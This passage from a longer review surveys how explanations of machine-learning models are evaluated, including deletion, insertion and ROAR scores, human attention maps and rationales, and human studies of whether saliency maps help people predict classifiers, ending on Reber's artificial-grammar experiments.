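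### Problems with deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion remove one kind of bias by taking people out of the scoring, but they have other problems. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images the network was trained on. If the score for "cow" falls, the program may have removed something important, or the network may handle such pictures badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this is. ResNet50 labelled 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the original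 drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on pictures like these.

They also built a dataset for which they knew the correct ranking. Each item had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the useless numbers first and deleted the numbers in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the informative numbers, three quarters of the way through.

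Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test picture, trains new networks on the altered pictures and measures their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. By this standard, several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random.

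Retraining takes computing time, and it also produces a different network from the one somebody wanted to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In the kitchen case, a map might correctly highlight the kitchen, but if researchers then remove the kitchen from every picture and retrain, the new network may learn to recognise women instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor ROAR score even though it was right about the original network. To address this, Hooker and colleagues remove pixels in stages and look for a sharp drop in accuracy once every redundant clue has gone. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network.

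Computing time is also an obstacle. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, which required training 120 networks. Training that many on ImageNet would have taken too long, so the paper reports ROAR results on a dataset of much smaller images.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later made a more damaging criticism in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. Removing half the pixels at random from photographs of birds left retrained networks with 71.0 per cent accuracy, while removing a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area left them with 28.2 per cent. Neither choice uses any knowledge of the network,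 so a method could beat Hooker and colleagues' random baseline, which removed scattered pixels, just because its maps are blotchy.

Deletion rankings also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50 using different fills, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill, so a researcher could make a favourite method look better by choosing a fill that suits it.

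They proved that this happens even with a model that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take a bright pixel with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and a dark one with a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the total by 0.9 for the bright pixel and 0.3 for the dark one, so the bright one appears more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 raises the total by an average of 0.5 for the bright pixel and 1.5 for the dark one, so the dark one appears more important. For such models, Picard and colleagues show that RISE is among the best possible methods when the fill is zero, but not when it is noise. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant fill for their deletion scores, and RISE works by turning parts of the picture black. This match may partly explain RISE's lead on deletion, although the proof covers only these simple models.

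Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 fills, but this was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike real photographs. A method scores well if its first few pixels quickly turn the picture into something the network can handle, even if the network didn't rely on those pixels in the original. Picard and colleagues propose a better fill, a synthetic image designed so that the network's second-to-last layer registers nothing. It removes information without making the pictures quite so strange, but there is still a trade-off between those two aims.

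Deletion and insertion can also disagree with each other, even if the fill causes no trouble. Imagine a photograph of two dogs and a lead. The network's score for "dog" is 0.5 if at least one dog is visible, plus 0.3 if the lead is visible. One map ranks the regions dog, lead, other dog, and another ranks them lead, dog, other dog. Using the same calculation as for the cow gives:

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
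|---|---:|---:|
| Dog, lead, other dog | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Lead, dog, other dog | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Deleting the lead lowers the score more than deleting one dog, because the other dog remains while nothing else in the picture can replace the lead. Inserting a single dog raises the score more than inserting the lead does. Neither map is wrong. Deletion tests which parts the network needs, insertion tests which parts are enough on their own, and a single ranking cannot always show both.

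The most convincing way to answer all these doubts is to plant a cause and check whether the saliency map highlights it. In a 2020 study, Petsiuk and colleagues added a blue dot at the top left corner of the box around every fire hydrant in a set of pictures, then trained an object detector on them. When they later moved the dot to an empty part of a scene, the detector could report a hydrant that wasn't there, and the saliency map for that false detection highlighted the dot. The researchers knew the dot was the cause because they had planted it and seen the detector's output change with it. However, the paper gives only a few examples and no success rate, and a bright dot is easier to identify than the mixture of clues a detector normally uses.

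### Where people look and which words they highlight

Boxes show where an object is, which is only loosely related to how people recognise it. Some researchers have therefore recorded which parts of an image people use to answer a question. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed Mechanical Turk workers a blurred photograph with a question, such as how many players were visible. The workers sharpened parts of the photograph by rubbing them with the mouse.

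At first the workers also had to find the answer, and they often stopped too early. Someone might sharpen two players, answer "two" and never discover the third. Das and colleagues got better maps by showing workers the answer and asking them to sharpen only as much as another person would need to answer the question. New volunteers who saw only these partly sharpened pictures answered 78.7 per cent of the questions correctly, against 80.0 per cent with the original photographs, so the maps did capture what people need.

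Das and colleagues then divided each picture into a 14 by 14 grid and compared how the human attention maps and the networks' own maps ranked the squares. The average rank correlation was 0.62 between different people's maps and 0.26 between people's maps and those of the best network. A program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer did better than the network, at 0.50, but largely because both its maps and the human ones favour the middle of the picture. When the researchers kept only human maps without that tendency, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the network's to 0.11.

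These figures support the conclusion that the networks were not "looking" where people look, but they would not justify marking the networks' maps as wrong. People's maps show which area is enough for a person, and Das and colleagues noticed that even this area is not unique, because any larger area containing the important part would also be enough.

In research on text, the close equivalent of a human-drawn box is a highlighted rationale, meaning the words or sentences that support the right answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven collections of texts in which people had highlighted rationales. The annotators agreed with one another fairly well, but they were justifying the correct answer, not a model's answer. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), workers on one of the collections had to highlight the words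 in a question that justified its correct answer.

DeYoung and colleagues used the highlights to measure plausibility and added two separate scores for faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the model's probability for its answer on the full text minus its probability with the rationale removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the probability on the full text minus the probability on the rationale alone, so a low value is good. These scores resemble deletion and insertion, with words in place of pixels.

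Both kinds of score are available for rationales made from the words with the highest attention weights and for rationales made with LIME. For film reviews, attention agreed better with the human highlights (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but LIME was more comprehensive (0.19 against 0.13). Attention agreed better with people in five of the seven collections, while LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all seven. LIME may have had an advantage on these two scores because it builds its explanations by altering the text and watching the output, which is much how the scores are measured. Even so, anyone who had used human highlights as the ground truth would usually have picked the explanation with less influence on the model's answer.

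Sometimes the same method does better on both standards. On e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, LIME beat attention on agreement with people and on both faithfulness scores. If a model has learned to use the same evidence as people, a faithful explanation will also match their highlights, but finding out whether it has requires measuring faithfulness separately.

### Why Saenko wanted both kinds of evaluation

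When Boston University asked Saenko which of her two studies had the better method, she answered that "we need both kinds of evaluations," by people and by programs. A program is the better evaluator in that it has no human biases, but people are the ones who have to use the machine. She also thought that the more important question was whether explanations help, for example by improving how well people work with a system, and that this needed much more research.

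Her 2020 study with Petsiuk used the automatic scores and the planted dot, and also asked people to compare saliency maps from a strong detector and a weaker one on objects that both had identified correctly. People preferred the strong detector's map in 50.2 per cent of responses and the weaker one's in 27.4 per cent. This result is useful if the maps are meant to help people choose a detector, but it isn't evidence that the preferred maps describe their detector more accurately, because the participants couldn't see what either detector had relied on.

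Researchers still use both boxes and automatic scores. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, lists the pointing game and a variant that calculates how much of a map's total brightness lies inside the box. It describes a high value on that variant as a sign of "higher fidelity in the explanation process", an inference that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had rejected seven years earlier. *Saliency-R1* (2026) takes deletion and insertion, previously used on networks that choose one label, and applies the same basic procedure to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers in text about pictures. It measures how the probability of the model's own response changes after removing or restoring 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels.

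Researchers now study the disagreement between scores in its own right. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They think the phrase "accurately represents the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results, so they do not expect a better formula to remove the disagreement. Someone has to settle these questions by considering what the explanation is for.

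Their example is a refused loan. American law requires the lender to tell the applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must reflect what the decision was based on. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons, and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unjustified. In this approach, human judgement helps decide which question an explanation should answer, but whether the answer is true still depends on how the model's output changes when its input does.

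## Training people to predict a model, with and without explanations

People can get a good forward simulation score without learning anything from an explanation. If the model is accurate, they can predict it well by giving the correct label every time, as in the earlier example of a network that labels white things as dogs.

People can also learn from the example outputs that come with the explanations, or concentrate harder because they have more to look at. Researchers therefore need to know how well people predict the model when they see the same examples and outputs without explanations. It also helps to pick test items on which the model is wrong half the time, so that someone who always gives the correct label scores only 50 per cent.

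### Predictions before and after explanations

According to *Evaluating Explainable AI*, no study before 2020 had isolated the effect of explanations in this way. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They tested them on two neural networks. One classified extracts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used records about individuals to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four stages:

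1. The student studied 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The student predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studied the original 16 examples again, now with an explanation of each output.
4. The student predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The change between the two sets of predictions measured the effect of the explanations. The explanations couldn't reveal the test answers, because they described inputs that weren't in the test.

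In the counterfactual simulation test, students saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, then repeated the task with explanations of the original outputs. The alteration changed the model's output half the time, so always answering "no change" would score 50 per cent.

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed the features that seemed to matter most, with a weight for each. Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a particular word, under which the model would very probably keep its output. The Prototype method used a model built to classify inputs by their similarity to stored examples, and showed the example it had found most similar. The Decision Boundary method edited the input step by step until the output changed. The Composite method combined the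 other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals. The two middle columns and the two right-hand columns group the same 2,166 responses differently.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
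| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records from a baseline of about 71 per cent, and Prototype explanations helped with counterfactual simulation, where the baseline was about 63 per cent.

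Even these gains are uncertain. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the table's 20 results would still pass the usual threshold by luck. The students completed 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, so the LIME result comes from only a few people. They also always made their predictions without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to any improvement. But the intervals are so wide that several of the other methods could have useful effects that this study was too small to detect.

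One of the altered reviews shows how an explanation can fail. The original called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified it as positive. The altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule for the original was that the word "bittersweet" was present, which gave students no information about a review without it. LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, including the three that changed. After seeing explanations, students gave 7 correct answers out of 13.

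The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. These ratings measure an explanation's plausibility, and they were a poor guide to how much it helped students predict the model. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income records. Composite explanations of the income records had an average rating of 5.10, second only to LIME's 5.36, but improved accuracy by just a third of a percentage point.

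Different tests may also need different explanations. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested people and found that faithfulness mattered for forward simulation, while robustness mattered for counterfactual simulation. A robust explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. Nofshin and colleagues also point out that another study ranked LIME best for counterfactual simulation, where Hase and Bansal had found Prototype better. The other study used a neural network in place of human participants, which may explain some of the disagreement.

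### Letting people edit the input

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned when they had to use it. They also couldn't test their own ideas on the model. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tried to fix both problems in a study of 173 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60 per cent of these right, against almost 90 per cent for the models, so participants couldn't predict the outputs well just by judging the reviews.

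For each of 20 training reviews, participants guessed the model's output, saw the answer, and then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, without changing the experience it described. The output and confidence updated as they edited. After every two training reviews, they did the same with a test review. During training, some groups saw highlights marking how much each word supposedly mattered, while control groups edited without highlights. No group saw highlights on the test reviews. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to roughly 225 texts.

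One of the models was linear. It added up a fixed weight for each word, so highlighting words by their weights described its calculation accurately. Yet participants who saw these highlights correctly predicted 54.5 per cent of its outputs (95 per cent interval 51.0–58.0), compared with 53.1 per cent (50.0–57.0) for those who didn't. The other model used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The control group correctly predicted 57.1 per cent of its outputs, and groups with four different kinds of explanation scored between 55.7 and 60.5 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

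The result for the linear model is more surprising, because researchers often describe linear models as inherently interpretable. But a hotel review contains dozens of words, and nobody can remember that many weights well enough to add them up. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people could predict a linear model's property price estimates when it used two features, but not when it used eight.

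Participants did better at changing BERT's output than at predicting it. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, then showed one group the 20 words that pushed this imitator most strongly towards "genuine" and the 20 that pushed it most towards "fake", along with highlights based on its weights. On the test reviews, when it could no longer see the word lists, this group reversed BERT's output 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.4 per cent for the control group. About 18 per cent of the group's insertions in the test contained a listed word, so people had remembered some of the words. LIME's highlights for individual reviews did not help. Participants who saw them reversed 7.7 per cent of outputs, which was not significantly lower than the control group's rate.

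I take this as evidence that people had learned something true about BERT, because they changed its output by editing the input rather than just judging what sounded convincing. Someone who knows a few influential words can push the output in one direction, but to predict the output they also need to know how all the other words add up. People can therefore score poorly on forward simulation and still have partial knowledge of the decision process.

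### Guessing which mistake an image classifier made

Another way to stop people from relying on the correct answer is to tell them what it is and ask for the model's wrong answer. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, did this with photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the photograph and its correct label, then picked the classifier's label from five options. The other four options were random labels from the classifier's roughly 1,000.

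Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the photograph, which made them worse at the task. In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 73 per cent of the time with the maps and 81 per cent without. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version that used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, with separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63 per cent with the maps and 73 per cent without.

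In the second experiment, the maps significantly reduced accuracy on two kinds of mistake. Accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent when the classifier had apparently confused two things that look alike, and from 59 to 41 per cent when it seemed to have relied on the surroundings, such as labelling a bathroom "shower curtain" when no curtain was visible. Accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly, when the classifier had relied on only part of an object or had labelled a different object in the picture.

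Shen and Huang don't know why the maps did harm. Workers saw all five maps at once, and some maps blacked out most of the photograph, so one clear map might have worked better. Studying isolated patches of an object may also make it harder to see a resemblance between the whole object and a wrong label.

### Guessing with no explanation at all

The workers who saw no maps did surprisingly well, given that random guessing would have scored 20 per cent. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found something similar with much stranger pictures. Adversarial images are designed to make a network give a wrong label. Some are ordinary photographs with small changes, while others look like meaningless patterns, such as an orange-yellow blob that a network labels "bagel".

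In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 of these patterns, each with two labels. One was the label given by AlexNet, an influential image network, and the other was chosen at random from AlexNet's labels for the other 47 patterns. Participants had to guess which label the machine had given. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance.

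Zhou and Firestone then gave people a harder test, in which they chose between AlexNet's top two labels for each picture, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Of these people, 91 per cent still did better than chance, as did 88 per cent of people choosing from all 48 labels. Further experiments gave similar results for pictures resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch and computer models of objects with misleading textures. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people's intuitions are a dependable guide to the labels a machine will give.

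One of their variations suggests a different reading. They showed a separate group the same 48 pictures and labels, but asked "What is this?" instead of what a machine would say. In this group, 90 per cent did better than chance, about the same as in the group asked about the machine. People seem to have picked the label they thought the picture most resembled, which sometimes matched AlexNet's. Saenko expected people to do something similar when asked to explain a network.

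Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, challenged both the measure and the choice of options. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random gets one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this method, 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. Average agreement in the two experiments with 48 labels was about 10 per cent, well above the 2 per cent expected by chance, but none of the 335 participants matched AlexNet on even half the pictures.

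Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the pictures and gave people four options for each. One group's wrong options were random labels from the original 48, and people in that group agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. The other group's wrong options were chosen to share something visible with the picture. For example, one picture contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano" with over 99 per cent confidence, and the options were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Agreement in this group was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance.

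The researchers picked these options by eye to be difficult, so neither 28.5 per cent nor 49.8 per cent is a neutral measure of human ability. When Zhou and Firestone used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, average agreement was still 61.6 per cent, against 50 per cent by chance. But the network had picked "volcano" from 1,000 labels, including all three difficult alternatives, and people could hardly do so when choosing only between "volcano" and those three.

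People's agreement with the network also depended on which pictures they saw. For the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues replaced the pictures people found most like each label with those they found least like it. Agreement fell from well above chance to below it, although the network was equally confident about both sets. The researchers also generated their own static-like pictures to fool two networks, and people agreed with the networks' labels for these no more often than expected by chance.

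People can often rule out labels that have nothing in common with a picture, which is what remains of the original claim. They may also recognise the few pictures that plainly resemble their label, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence. People and networks may share some weaker sensitivities. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that changes designed to fool networks also affect people. But people can respond to a picture as a network does without knowing what the network responded to. The same caution applies to the high scores in Shen and Huang's study, which also used random wrong options.

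### Where teaching worked

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) report the clearest success in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, based on tests with 1,150 people. They objected to testing the same people first without explanations and then with them, because people learn along the way, so each participant saw only one kind of explanation or none.

Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. The explanations were saliency maps, which appeared only with the training images. People could look back at those images during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory. One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of each image without using the model, to account for the chance that any map would make people pay more attention.

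The study used three tasks. In one, the model distinguished huskies from wolves, but relied on whether the background was snow or grass. In another, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and the researchers chose families that people couldn't tell apart by leaf shape. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the model misclassified half the images, so recognizing the animals didn't help people predict its answers.

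The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds for three of the six kinds of map. Asterisks mark a significant improvement over no map.

| Shown with the training images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
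| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves but didn't help with foxes. The unrelated maps didn't produce similar gains, so extra attention can't explain the improvement.

Colin and colleagues investigated why the benefit varied. Maps with better deletion scores, a common automatic measure of faithfulness, were no more useful to people, and possibly less. The complexity of the maps also explained little. The benefit was most strongly related to how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A saliency map shows which area of an image matters to the model, but not which feature of that area. If it highlights snow behind one animal and grass behind another, most people can work out the rule. If it highlights the ears of two species of fox, they still don't know whether the model responds to the ears' length,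 shape or colour. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with 465 people and a new type of explanation. The method finds a small set of internal features that can reproduce the model's output. It then blurs parts of the image until one of those features switches off, and shows people the part responsible. The blurring therefore links each highlighted area to something the model computed, although it may also disturb the model.

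For huskies and wolves, people who had seen these explanations predicted 85 per cent of outputs correctly, a significant improvement on the 68 per cent for people who had seen none. The new explanations also beat two older methods that look for recurring visual concepts. With one of those, *CRAFT* (2022), people did slightly worse than with no explanation. A second task used otters and beavers instead of leaves. Accuracy was 98 per cent with the new explanations and 89 per cent without, but Geng and colleagues report a significant advantage only over the two older methods. For foxes, again, none of the methods did better than giving no explanation.

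Where teaching worked, the model chose between two outputs, and much of its behaviour depended on a few cues that recurred across inputs. People could see or name these cues once their attention was drawn to them. Snow and grass were such cues, as were the columns of an income record, which are the same for every person. BERT's cue words were too, though people learned to change BERT's outputs rather than predict them. Most failures involved cues that varied between inputs, differences that people couldn't make out, or more weights than anyone could add up.

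### Newer studies and simulated participants

Most other recent studies do little to change this mixed picture, partly because several lack the precautions that Hase and Bansal introduced. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people classified texts themselves, then saw an explanation of the model's output for each text and predicted that output. The researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so someone who always gave the correct label would have predicted the output that often. The explanation could also reveal the output.

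*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports much larger gains. People watched a program act and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and immediately predicted the same action again. In one comparison, reading the explanation multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 14. Explanations written by human experts helped about as much as those from a language model, which gives some support to the idea that people can usefully explain a machine's behaviour. But because people answered the same question both times, the study can't show whether they learned a rule they could apply to new situations.

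*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) takes its name from a stricter standard, under which a machine must improve people's performance by explaining what it has learned. The study compares people who study examples with people who study a machine's explanations, and tests both on new cases. Earlier work had met this standard with logic programs, text and images as explanations, but experts had to prepare them for each new subject. In the 2025 study, explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people the strategy. Two 2026 studies also test forward simulation with human participants. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* uses a simulated AI with a known rule, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses a language model's explanations of its own outputs.

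An explanation can also mislead people by crediting the wrong part of an image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026, *Keeping Parts Honest*) examined image classifiers that report how much evidence each part of an object contributed. When they painted over a part with the image's average colour, existing classifiers still credited that part with 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence. These networks mix information from across the image, so evidence credited to a bird's wing may come from somewhere else. A person could wrongly learn from such an explanation that the wing was decisive, and might still predict the classifier's decisions on ordinary images well.

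Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models as the participants. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model studies examples of another model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its outputs for new inputs. This makes it practical to compare many explanation methods, but it doesn't measure what people can learn. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated participants can bypass the explanations. A language model that can already work out the correct label may predict an accurate classifier's outputs very well without them, so these experiments need a control condition as much as human studies do.

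## People who predict a known rule correctly but describe it wrongly

Researchers can tell whether someone has described a model's rule correctly only if they know how the model decides, and with a trained network they rarely do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Gregor Baer and three colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology avoided this problem by choosing a simple rule themselves and presenting its outputs to 200 people as an AI's decisions. The participants had to predict further decisions and then describe the pattern behind them.

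### A classifier with a known rule

Participants saw a series of jagged curves and predicted whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. Baer and colleagues made each 200-point curve by adding a bump to a random walk, in which each point lies a small random step above or below the previous one. The bump covered 30 points at a random place along the curve. The AI answered A if the bump was a peak and B if it was a valley.

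A random walk has peaks and valleys about as large as the added bump, so people could not easily find the bump by eye. A coloured highlight, similar to a saliency map, showed where the bump was but not whether it went up or down. People had to look at the curve under the highlight and learn from experience that peaks went with A and valleys with B. They also couldn't simply give the correct label, as people could in many earlier simulation studies, because nobody has prior ideas about which abstract curves belong in class A.

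The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. For one group, the highlight was in the right place, apart from some noise that made it look like the output of a real explanation method. For the other three groups, they shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped the bump. Everyone practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The highlight stayed visible throughout. Half the curves were in each class, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

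| Overlap of highlight and bump | People | Average accuracy on the test | Stated the right rule | Stated a wrong rule | Stated no rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with 70 per cent overlap than with the fully correct highlight (95 per cent interval 7.0–22.2), and 16.5 points lower with 55 per cent overlap (9.0–24.0). Reducing overlap from 85 to 70 per cent also lowered accuracy significantly, by 8.1 points. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, since the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy had little room left to fall after 70 per cent. It barely changed between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

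Few people in the first group scored near the average of 69 per cent. Some stayed near 50 per cent, while 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Moving the highlight therefore seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

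It is unclear why more than half of the first group failed to reach 80 per cent when they had a correct highlight in front of them. Asked about the pattern, six people in the group described only the highlight, with one answering that the AI "focused on the hot areas". These people may never have considered what the curve was doing under the highlight.

### What the good predictors said

After the test, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders read all 200 answers and marked an answer right if it named local peaks or troughs, and wrong if it named something else, such as the curve's overall trend, its variability or the position of the highlight. People who reported no pattern, or described only the highlight, counted as stating no rule.

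Among the 51 people who had the correct highlight, the stated rules and the test scores fit together like this:

| Stated rule | Scored at least 80% | Scored below 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong | 9 | 22 |
| None | 2 | 4 |

Of the 23 people who predicted the AI well, 12 stated the right rule, nine stated a wrong one and two stated none. The nine had learned something true about the classifier, even though they described it wrongly. Their scores were not just luck, since someone guessing at random gets 16 or more out of 20 right about six times in a thousand, and a group of 51 guessers would most likely include nobody who did.

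Twelve of the 14 people who stated the right rule also predicted well, so in this group a correct description was a good sign that the person could use the rule. A wrong or missing description was a much weaker sign that someone had learned nothing, because 11 of the other 37 people also predicted well.

With 85 per cent overlap, a correct description was a weaker sign that someone could predict well. Seventeen people stated the right rule, but only eight of them scored at least 80 per cent. Perhaps the shifted highlight made the rule harder to apply. Some may also have understood the rule less well than their answers suggested, since the coders could accept a brief mention of "peaks" from someone with only a vague idea of how the peaks mattered.

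People's own sense of understanding was an even worse guide. In the group with correct highlights, 59 per cent (about 30 people) agreed that they understood how the AI worked, twice as many as could state the rule. In the group with 55 per cent overlap, 37 per cent (about 18 of 48) still agreed, although only two named the right pattern. The correlation between ratings and test scores was weak to moderate when the highlight was correct (0.28 to 0.43 across five questions) and mostly close to zero when it wasn't.

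### Why someone might predict well and describe badly

The skill may be hard to put into words. Few people have to describe a jagged line, and someone might learn to recognise a class A curve without forming a sentence about it. However, the right answer needed only everyday words such as "peak", and 12 good predictors gave it.

Another possibility is that people learned to use the highlight without learning the rule. For example, a participant might notice that the highlighted stretch in class A tends to sit higher than the curve on either side, and later write that the AI looks for "an upward trend". Their predictions would nearly always match those of someone looking for peaks, but the coders would probably mark the description wrong. One written answer is not enough to tell whether the participant misunderstood the rule or just described it loosely.

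Some of the gap may also come from the coding. The two coders initially agreed on 173 of the 200 answers and settled the other 27 by discussion. If they disagreed at the same rate on answers from the 23 good predictors, about three of those answers were in doubt, too few to account for nine wrong rules. But both coders could have made the same mistakes because they followed the same guidelines. In the groups with misplaced highlights, a participant could also accurately describe what the highlight covered and still be marked wrong.

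Baer and colleagues treat this part of the study, which rests on 23 people, as exploratory. Their classifier followed one simple rule and never made a mistake. It was not a neural network, which may combine many cues and get some inputs wrong. Every group also saw some kind of highlight, so we can't tell how much the correct ones helped, or whether the misplaced ones were merely useless or drew people away from the bump.

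### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

Psychologists have known about this gap since the 1960s. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters. One group got random strings, and the other got strings from an artificial grammar, a small map of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit and writing down the letters on the way produces a grammatical string.

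Sawyer (1996), in *Implicit and Explicit Learning in Psychology and SLA*, reproduces one of Reber's grammars. It allows TXS, TSXS and TSSXXVV, because an opening T can lead to any number of S's before the next X. It does not allow SXS, because no path begins with S. The grammar is a small map of arrows, but some of them form loops, so it can generate infinitely many strings.

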